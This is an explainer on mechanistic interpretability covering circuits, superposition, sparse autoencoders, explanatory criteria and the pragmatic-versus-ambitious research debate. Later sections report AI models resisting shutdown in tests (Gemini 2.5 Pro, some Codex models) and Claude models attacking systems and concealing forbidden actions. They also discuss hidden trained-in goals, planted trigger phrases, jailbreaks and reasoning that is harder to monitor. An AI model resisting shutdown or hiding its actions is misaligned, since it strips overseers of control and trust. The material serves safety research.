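# Mechanistic Interpretability: Recovering Specific Facts About Trained Networks and Checking Them

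## What a mechanistic question about a trained network is

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers over many examples until the outputs are good. Nobody picks the individual numbers, so a company can run a network that translates contracts or writes software without anyone there knowing what method it uses. A mechanistic question is about which steps in that method, or in a specific part of it, lead from one kind of input to one kind of output, and where in the network those steps happen. People ask such questions to predict a network's behaviour, to find what it represents, or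 to locate a mechanism that someone has hidden in it.

### How a network turns an input into an output

A network small enough to compute by hand has most of the parts that matter. It takes two switches, x₁ and x₂, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and has to report whether their settings are different or the same. It first computes two intermediate numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. From h₁ and h₂ the network computes a score for each answer:

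"different" = h₁ − 2h₂

"same" = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂

The two units that compute h₁ and h₂ are neurons, and their values on a given input are their activations. Neurons at the same stage form a layer; this network has one such layer, and large networks have dozens. The multipliers, such as the −2, are weights. Training sets the weights and the added constants (together, the parameters), which then stay the same for every input. The output scores are logits. The network's answer is the option with the higher logit, or a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, so logits of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%.

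| Switches | h₁ | h₂ | "different" | "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The method is easy to see from the weights here. The first neuron counts the switches that are on, the second is above zero only when both are on, and the score for "different" subtracts twice the second neuron's value to cancel a count of two. We call this the counting network. A second network, the subtracting network, has other weights and gives exactly the same logits on all four rows without counting. One of its neurons computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The score for "different" is their sum, and the score for "same" is 1 minus that sum.

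Language models use a larger design, the transformer, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in a form suited to taking it apart. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. That list starts off the residual stream, a running total at each token's position to which every later layer adds its output. Two sorts of layer alternate. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers contain neurons like the ones above and process each position separately. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position to another. For a position i, a head computes a share A_ij for each position j up to and including i, with the shares adding up to 1, and then adds

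W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

to the stream at i. Here x_j is the stream at position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O hold weights that fix what the head picks up and in what form it delivers it. A last matrix turns the final stream into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and those logits give the prediction for the next token.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits of a simple transformer can also be split into a sum of contributions, one from each route through the network. A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone, which is enough to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) splits up a prediction made by a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Given text ending in "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicted "E", although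 none of its three routes ranked "E" first. The direct route from the current token scored " Mrs" highest, the attention route "ely" and the MLP route "ATION". "E" had the highest total because it was the only continuation that all three routes scored fairly high, so anyone who looked at just one route would have misjudged the prediction.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). Working at OpenAI, they proposed that single neurons and even single weights deserve serious study, and they spent thousands of hours studying them in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories.

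A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that some part of the network represents. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times one activation plus 0.6 times another. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In the curve circuit, a curve neuron has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues supported this interpretation with seven kinds of evidence, including the photographs that activate the neurons most and a replacement circuit with hand-set weights. They could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also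 activates the neurons.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make the weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

The leading hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two numbers if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. When the first two are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme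 works well as long as features rarely occur together. That fits what Olah and colleagues saw in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. To recover such directions, researchers use tools like sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary of directions.

There is no settled definition of a feature. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, points out that if any function of the input qualifies, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". A definition limited to properties that people can put into words would exclude anything a network represents that people have no concept for.

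A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that probes pick up correlations, and the subtracting network shows how that can mislead. When one switch is on, a probe on the network's two neurons can tell which one. But the output only adds the two activations together, so exchanging them doesn't change it, and the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. The same probe would fail on the counting network, where both settings give activations of 1 and 0. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require more than a successful probe before they call something a representation. Following Jacqueline Harding, they require that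 the activations carry information about the property, which a probe can show, but also that removing the information harms the network's performance and that inserting it from another input can make the network mistake one case for the other.

### What it does, what mattered and how it works

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". People can make quite different kinds of claims about this result.

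A behavioural claim describes what the network does, such as completing this sentence correctly or giving the right capital for most American cities. We can check it just by running the model. An attribution claim identifies which parts of the input mattered, here presumably "Dallas" and "capital" much more than "Fact". We can test it by changing words. If we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", the answer becomes Sacramento. A mechanistic claim describes the steps between input and output. The model might have memorised a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", or it might first arrive at Texas and then at the capital of Texas. Both possibilities fit the behavioural and attribution claims equally well.

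To decide between them, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for the model, with 30 million features, and found in it groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying the name of a capital. They then tested the hypothesis this suggested on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Next, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with the Oakland sentence. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital, so this is good evidence that the model has a step through the state and that this step can determine the answer. The experiment doesn't rule out other routes, and Lindsey and colleagues did find a shortcut running alongside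 this one. They also present the case as one of their successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The difference between these claims matters most on inputs that nobody has tried. The counting and subtracting networks behave identically on the four switch settings, so an attribution test that flips switches and measures the logits will give the same results for both. If we replace the switches with dials that go up to 2 and set them to 2 and 0, the counting network gets h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, scores "different" at 0 and "same" at 1, and wrongly answers "same". The subtracting network scores "different" at 2 and answers correctly. Someone who knew the mechanisms could have predicted both answers without running either network. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction: attribution work is about why a model made one particular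 decision, while mechanistic work is about how the model solves a whole class of problems.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Researchers use "mechanistic" loosely and sometimes inconsistently. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict definition, an explanation of a neural network is mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns only the network, the part that turns a text into scores for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a procedure for choosing tokens from those scores, and perhaps search tools or several models working together. The condition excludes explanations of the whole system, including any that rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this boundary is partly an accident of how the field developed. It also has a drawback, because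 in practice people always use a whole system.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If a pen falls off a desk, "the aether pushed it" gives a cause and an effect but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. This condition rules out convenient fictions that help a person predict a network without matching anything in it. To judge whether a feature is real, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and also the results of intervening on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. The argument is strong because it requires correct activations as well as correct outputs. For example, "It counts the switches" predicts every output of the subtracting network but gets the activations wrong on two of the four settings.

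A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten" gives a real reason but no steps. Correlations don't qualify either. Ice cream sales rise on days with more shark attacks, but neither causes the other. Statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", and appeals to a general law, such as "the rod got longer because metals expand when heated", also leave out the steps. In explanations of networks, statements of purpose are probably the easiest of these to mistake for mechanisms. For example, "the second neuron is there to handle the case where both switches are on" leaves out what the neuron receives, what it computes and where the result goes.

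Ayonrinde and Jaburi list falsifiability without explaining it, but Olah and colleagues had already described what it would involve: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. An account that would fit any result of such an edit is not falsifiable. For the counting network, the explanation above predicts that setting both outgoing weights of the second neuron to zero will make the answer wrong when both switches are on and leave the other three answers unchanged. This is what happens, and the logits with both switches on become 2 for "different" and −1 for "same".

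The definition excludes much neighbouring work, including research that starts from a human concept and looks for it in the activations, often with probes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also lists concept-based interpretability as a separate category, but Sharkey and colleagues count it as one of the field's two main approaches. The label matters little, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they intend no judgement about which work is valuable. Their conditions are more useful as a list of things to check when somebody claims to know how a network does something.

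### Why access to the weights is not enough

Someone who has a copy of a network can inspect every weight, record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. Few sciences allow anything like this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the obstacle to a theory of how networks learn is complexity rather than opacity, and the same holds for understanding a finished network. In a sense, we can always explain a single output completely by writing down every multiplication and addition that led to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a record amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. But the record is far too long to take in, and it covers only one input.

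Trained networks are usually compared to compiled software. A compiler turns source code with named variables into machine instructions that contain no names. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the same series as *Zoom In*, likens understanding a network to reverse engineering a large compiled program, with the weights as the instructions. Olah extends the comparison by matching the architecture to the processor, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a feature direction to a variable. A weight means nothing until one knows what the activations at its two ends represent, just as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to interpret than a compiled program, which tends to keep one thing in one place in memory.

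Turner and colleagues rewrote their one-layer model, which has 2.9 million parameters, as direct connections between items that a person can name or hope to name: tokens, positions in the text, learned features and output scores. The rewritten model has about 331 million connections. The direct route alone joins 5,120 possible inputs to 4,096 possible outputs through a residual stream of 256 numbers. Training cannot set these roughly 21 million connections independently, and some come out wrong. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, so someone reading the token's connections from the strongest down would start with an error.

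Ranking the connections by their effect on the output works better than ranking them by size. Turner and colleagues could delete the 70% with the least effect while raising the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with an error of roughly 3.3 at the end of training. But that still leaves about 100 million connections to interpret in a single-layer model. They suspect that a better ranking wouldn't reduce this number much, because the problem is the parts they chose to describe the model with.

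## Stating the question and what would answer it

Nobody can interpret 100 million connections one by one, so an investigation has to start from a narrower question than "how does this network work?" The right question depends on whether the aim is to predict behaviour, find features or locate a hidden mechanism. For each aim, there is an easier way to get the same kind of answer without understanding the network, and if it works just as well, the question didn't need a mechanistic answer.

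### Three questions about one model

Suppose a furniture shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. The model reads a customer's message and ends its reply with "approved" or "refused". The shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery.

| Aim | Question | Form of the answer | Test of success | Cheap rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | How often will the model approve a request that comes too late? | A rate for a stated set of requests, with a margin of error | The rate matches what the model goes on to do | Run the model on a sample and count |
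| Finding features | Does the model represent whether a customer is angry? | A property, and the neuron or direction that represents it | The description predicts activations on new messages, and changing them has the expected effect | Train a simple probe, or ask the model in a prompt |
| Locating a hidden mechanism | Has someone planted a phrase that makes the model approve anything? | The phrase, its effect and the parts that connect the two | The phrase works, and disabling those parts stops it working | Audit the model from outside, through its replies |

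Sampling is hard to beat on the first question. If the shop runs the model on 10,000 late requests and it approves 200, the rate is 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. A mechanistic explanation has a better chance of improving on sampling when the event is rare. Suppose the model reveals another customer's address once in a million requests. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no such case, which shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, or 300 times the true rate. Someone who could work out from the weights which messages lead to the address could estimate the rate without waiting for one to appear. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, builds its definition of an explanation around estimates of this kind.

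For the second question, the right rival depends on what the shop wants. If it wants to pass angry customers to a human, a probe that spots them 95% of the time is enough, whether or not the model uses the information. If the shop suspects that the model gives refunds to people who shout, it needs to know whether the model uses the information.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a planted phrase, because whoever planted it will have chosen something customers never write. Four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10¹⁶ phrases. But an outside audit doesn't have to sample at random. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which teams searched a model for a goal that other researchers had trained into it. The team that could only send messages and read replies failed. A later analysis nevertheless found some promising outside techniques, such as getting the model to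 speak as a different character that has the same knowledge but is less inclined to hide it.

An answer to one of the three questions may not answer the others. Suppose the shop knows that the model approves 2% of late requests. Those approvals could come from angry messages, misread dates or both, so the rate doesn't show whether an anger feature is involved. It also wouldn't reveal a planted phrase that appears in one late request in ten million, because the phrase would change the rate by at most 0.00001 percentage points.

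Suppose a researcher finds a direction for anger and shows that increasing it makes approval more likely. The approval rate still depends on how many angry people write in and on everything else that affects the model's decisions, and the phrase may work without involving anger. An auditor who found the phrase and disabled it would learn very little about the ordinary requests that make up the 2%.

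### Making "does the model plan?" testable

People often ask whether language models plan. As worded, the question can't be tested, because almost any preparation could count as planning and so no evidence could rule out a yes. To make it testable, a researcher has to specify the behaviour, the inputs, the level of detail, the error allowed and the baseline.

The behaviour in question could be how a model that writes rhyming couplets chooses the last word of the second line. The model might choose that word before starting the line and then write towards it, or it might write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. The inputs could be 500 first lines that end in words rhyming with "night", none of which the researchers looked at while forming their hypothesis. The claim could be that middle-layer activations at the line break carry the chosen word and that later layers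 use it. At this level of detail, the claim specifies the layers and the position in the text, but not particular neurons.

If this claim is right, copying the line-break activations from a poem that the model would finish with "kite" into one that it would finish with "light" should make the second poem end in "kite", and the words before it should lead up to a kite. Both endings rhyme with "night", so the rhyme sound alone can't explain a change, but the subject could, since a poem that ends in "kite" is probably about wind or the sky. The baseline should therefore be the same operation with activations from another poem about wind that the model would finish with a different word, such as "flight".

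The researchers must also say in advance how much error they will accept. They might require the copied ending to appear in at least 60% of the poems, and at least 40 percentage points more often than with the baseline. If it appears in 12% of the poems, compared with 10% for the baseline, the claim is false.

A negative result shows only that the claim is false for that place in the network and for poems like these. The model might hold the word in other layers, or it might plan ahead when writing code but not verse. A positive result would be just as narrow, so the choice of inputs matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters returns to the reasons Elhage and colleagues gave for the field in 2021. They hoped to explain known problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. Results from five hundred couplets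 are weak evidence about problems in such models.

### The explanatory virtues

Sometimes two explanations both seem to hold up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research groups whose accounts of the same model on the same algorithmic task contradict each other. To help choose between such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected criteria they call explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science, and gave formulas for most of them. An explanation must first meet their four conditions for being mechanistic, which include falsifiability. The virtues then help to rank the explanations that meet those conditions.

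An explanation's accuracy is the probability it gives to the data people had when they proposed it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they did not have, preferably of a new kind. An explanation is more precise the more it rules out, so "the model considers many factors" is imprecise. A good explanation should also be free of contradictions, be plausible given what people already know, and ideally appeal to general laws about neural networks.

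An explanation's simplicity can be measured by its number of parts, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can give different results. For example, an account of one neuron that lists 200 special cases has only one part but a very long description.

Unification is about explaining observations together. Suppose we explain the refund model's decisions by claiming that it treats ten requests from one family alike, without specifying whether it approves or refuses them. Each decision taken alone has a probability of 1/2, so if the decisions were independent, the probability of ten approvals would be 1/1,024. Under the explanation, the probability is 1/2, which is 512 times higher, a gain of 9 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this gain co-explanation when they measure it on actual data, and unification when it is the expected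 gain if the explanation is true.

The last virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary: nobody can adjust it to fit awkward new facts without making it worse. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it raises

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

They consider this virtue, simplicity and fruitfulness the most important of all.

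Making an explanation more accurate often makes it more complicated. Suppose the refund model decides 1,000 requests, and the explanation "it counts the days since delivery and approves up to 30" is right about 960 of them. A researcher can raise that to 1,000 by adding a list of the 40 exceptions, but the explanation is then much longer, and it will do no better than the short one on the next 1,000 requests unless the same exceptions come back.

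By the formula, adding the list to the short explanation gains almost nothing. If the short explanation gives each of its predictions a probability of 96%, it loses about 242 bits on accuracy, mostly because of the 40 exceptions. The list removes this loss but takes about 238 bits to write down. Now suppose that 35 of the exceptions concern children's beds. Adding "and it approves anything about children's beds" to the short explanation reduces the loss to about 45 bits. Even if that clause takes 30 bits to write, it saves more than 160 bits overall.

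A complete record of a network's arithmetic is perfectly accurate but far from simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also judge it unfruitful, and easy to vary because changing a single weight slightly usually doesn't change what the model does.

It is less clear how much the virtues help to settle a real dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that they are signs of truth, so a simpler explanation is more likely to be right, all else being equal. But they also say that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity, and nothing in training forces a network to use a method that people find simple. The framework is more convincing as a guide to what current work neglects. For example, researchers usually study one circuit at a time and rarely ask how it relates to others, so circuit explanations do badly on unification.

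### The dispute over goals

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people with different purposes will weigh the virtues differently, and the field's leading teams have been changing their purposes. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that this goal still felt far out of reach, while partial understanding had already produced useful results. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders without knowing how much better scores mattered, and the autoencoders then did poorly on several practical tasks. They also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, might arrive fairly soon.

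They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. If the goal is to catch a future model that hides its intentions, a proxy task might be to extract a secret that other researchers have trained into a current model. The team allows any method and tries the simplest first. One of the best methods for extracting such secrets was to write the start of the model's answer, with words like "My secret plan is", and let the model continue.

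One of their case studies didn't involve activations. While solving maths problems in a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time. That is good evidence for this explanation of Gemini's behaviour in the test, but the explanation may not hold for other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally after the same clarification.

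A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Its main goal had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how these work together. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why they did so.

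Another reason is that methods that don't look inside the model may be getting weaker. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the method that worked on Gemini's shutdown test will work less often. Both teams have become more practical, but the DeepMind team often found that it didn't need to look inside the model, while Lindsey's reasons make doing so more important.

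Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he wrote in a personal capacity in December 2025. He compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by printing a few values. Each printout gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer look at everything, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Looking inside matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest and that it is pretending to be. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning. Someone who knows why the fix works has a better chance of noticing in time.

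Gao argues that progress in ambitious interpretability research can be measured. One test replaces a model's activations with the values that an explanation predicts and checks whether the model still performs well. Another removes everything outside a proposed circuit. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can explain roughly as complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new work, as he partly acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing one.

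A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anybody can reach the goal, because a person can't keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since to be certain of any answer we would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. In the refund model, for example, a perfect account of how it counts the days would still be wrong about messages that contain the planted phrase. We could settle for explanations that are robust without being certain, but the commenter sees little difference between that and the pragmatic approach.

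Another commenter does see a difference. If developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, they may only be teaching it to hide the problem better. With a deeper understanding, they could correct the cause instead. This is probably the best argument for the ambitious side, but it depends on getting that understanding in time.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chooses its work. In a comment on their post, he argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Interpretability has small examples of this too. Christopher Potts points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different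 type of language model. Ngo criticized other parts of AI safety research more harshly and called pragmatic interpretability more principled than they are.

Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it because they enjoy it. As a compromise, they let people explore for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then look for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. Someone replying to Ngo added that most of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

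A well-known weakness of proxy tasks is that people can get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only reacts when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every model that lies without writing such a sentence. They advise researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to test methods on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their post, objects that they don't say who should do this, when, or how. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, arguing that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that use fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, the ones that survive will be those with the best scores, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

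The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. The task can be as simple as predicting what a particular intervention will do and then trying it. This answers the second objection better than the first, because researchers can also choose predictions that are easy to get right. Having outsiders set a new test after the method is finished would help. Gao's measures need the same precaution, because he expects researchers to find flaws in them and replace them, and because the sparse autoencoder scores that disappointed the DeepMind team were also meant to track understanding.

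Part of the dispute is factual and concerns how readable trained networks are. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, has become much more optimistic. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he no longer accepts superposition as the explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1. He also reports a preliminary audit of the 32-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. He estimates that roughly 90% of these units have one main job and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, the ambitious goal is closer than the DeepMind team assumed. But researchers would still have to show that explanations built from these neurons account for what the whole network does. In December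 2025, Gao wrote that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests of this.

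## Choosing the parts in which to describe the network

Researchers explain a network by describing what certain parts of it do, so their choice of parts limits what they can explain. For language models, these parts are mostly single neurons, directions found with probes, or the dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns.

Suppose we want an "anger" part in our explanation of the refund model. A good part is easy to describe, here as "the customer is angry". It is active on few inputs, so we only have to consider a handful of parts for any one message. Someone who has read its description can predict which new messages will activate it. And later layers use it, so changing it can change the model's decisions. A part can have only some of these properties. For example, the probe on the subtracting network read a property that was easy to describe and predict, but the network didn't use it.

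The main advantage of neurons is that they are already units of the network's calculation, whether or not people can make sense of them, because ReLU or a similar function acts on each one separately. The main objection has been that so many neurons are polysemantic. Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers. The residual stream has no natural units, because in most designs we could rotate all its directions together, adjust the weights to match and get the same outputs.

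Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, but they need labelled examples and find only the properties that people thought to look for. They can also help researchers decide whether a single neuron is enough to describe a property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only k neurons, and varied k. If a probe with one neuron does almost as well as a probe with thousands, that neuron mostly captures the property. If accuracy keeps rising up to 50 neurons, the property is spread across many neurons.

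A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and may turn up properties that nobody had thought of. But it is a second network, so some of what it finds may come from its own training rather than from the network being studied.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations x into strengths for the items in a dictionary, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild x. Each item i has a direction for reading, eᵢ, a direction for writing, dᵢ, and a constant, bᵢ. In a simple version, the item's strength is

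fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ · x multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The reconstruction is the sum of the writing directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the directions and constants over many activations to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active item, and λ sets how large the penalty is. The writing directions have to keep a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long, without making anything sparser.

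The three directions from the superposition example, 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional space, can serve as a small dictionary. Each item uses one direction for both reading and writing. Suppose every constant is −0.2, λ is 0.4 and the activations are (2, 0), so the first feature is present with strength 2.

| Item | Direction | Reading | With the constant | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
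| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |

The decoder returns (1.8, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.76. A strength of 2 would have given a perfect reconstruction but a loss of 0.80. Training therefore produces a strength that is slightly too small. Newer designs reduce the problem by keeping only the k strongest items, or by setting everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaving the rest unchanged.

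A real SAE works the same way, but with thousands of activations and a dictionary of tens of thousands or millions of items. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an item most strongly and describe the item. These steps don't test whether the network uses it.

### Why a good reconstruction isn't enough

A dictionary with two items per neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, can reconstruct activations perfectly, but we learn nothing from it. A good reconstruction score therefore means little unless the dictionary is also sparse, and even a score that combines reconstruction and sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary.

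Suppose that in the refund model anger adds (1, 0) to some activations and lateness adds (0, 1), and that later layers use the two separately. An angry message about a late request gives (1, 1). If the dictionary has one item for anger and one for lateness, each has a strength of 1, and the penalty is 0.80 when λ is 0.4. A single item for "angry and late" points along (0.71, 0.71) and needs a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 0.57. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, so if the dictionary has room for a third item, training will tend to add the combined one, although the model has no such unit. The "late" item will then have a strength of zero on angry late messages, and someone who relied on it might conclude that the model had not detected the lateness.

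Many SAEs also reconstruct less well than their scores suggest. A common test replaces the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this with one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the error on a linear scale, which obscured this loss. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is a much greater loss of ability. Bushnaq also pointed out that an SAE could miss half the model's features, or even 90% of them, and still raise the error by only a fraction of a unit.

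Better scores haven't reliably made SAEs more useful. Newer designs have lowered reconstruction error at the same level of sparsity, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. SAEs trained on networks with random weights have even produced features that look interpretable.

### DeepMind's negative results

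In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well SAEs did on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They trained detectors on some prompts and tested them on others that used new jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They expected a detector limited to a few SAE items to do well on the new jailbreaks, because a few well-chosen items might capture harmful intent itself. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it might instead pick up accidental quirks of the training prompts.

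The ordinary probes did best, with nearly perfect results even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used only the best single SAE item couldn't fit the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 items fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority.

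Other groups had similar experiences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for an advantage from using SAEs in difficult conditions, such as few training examples or some wrong labels, and didn't find a consistent one. Simple methods without an SAE were about as good as SAEs at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, which had at first seemed to be a strength of SAEs. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, said on the podcast Latent Space that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes beat SAE features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information.

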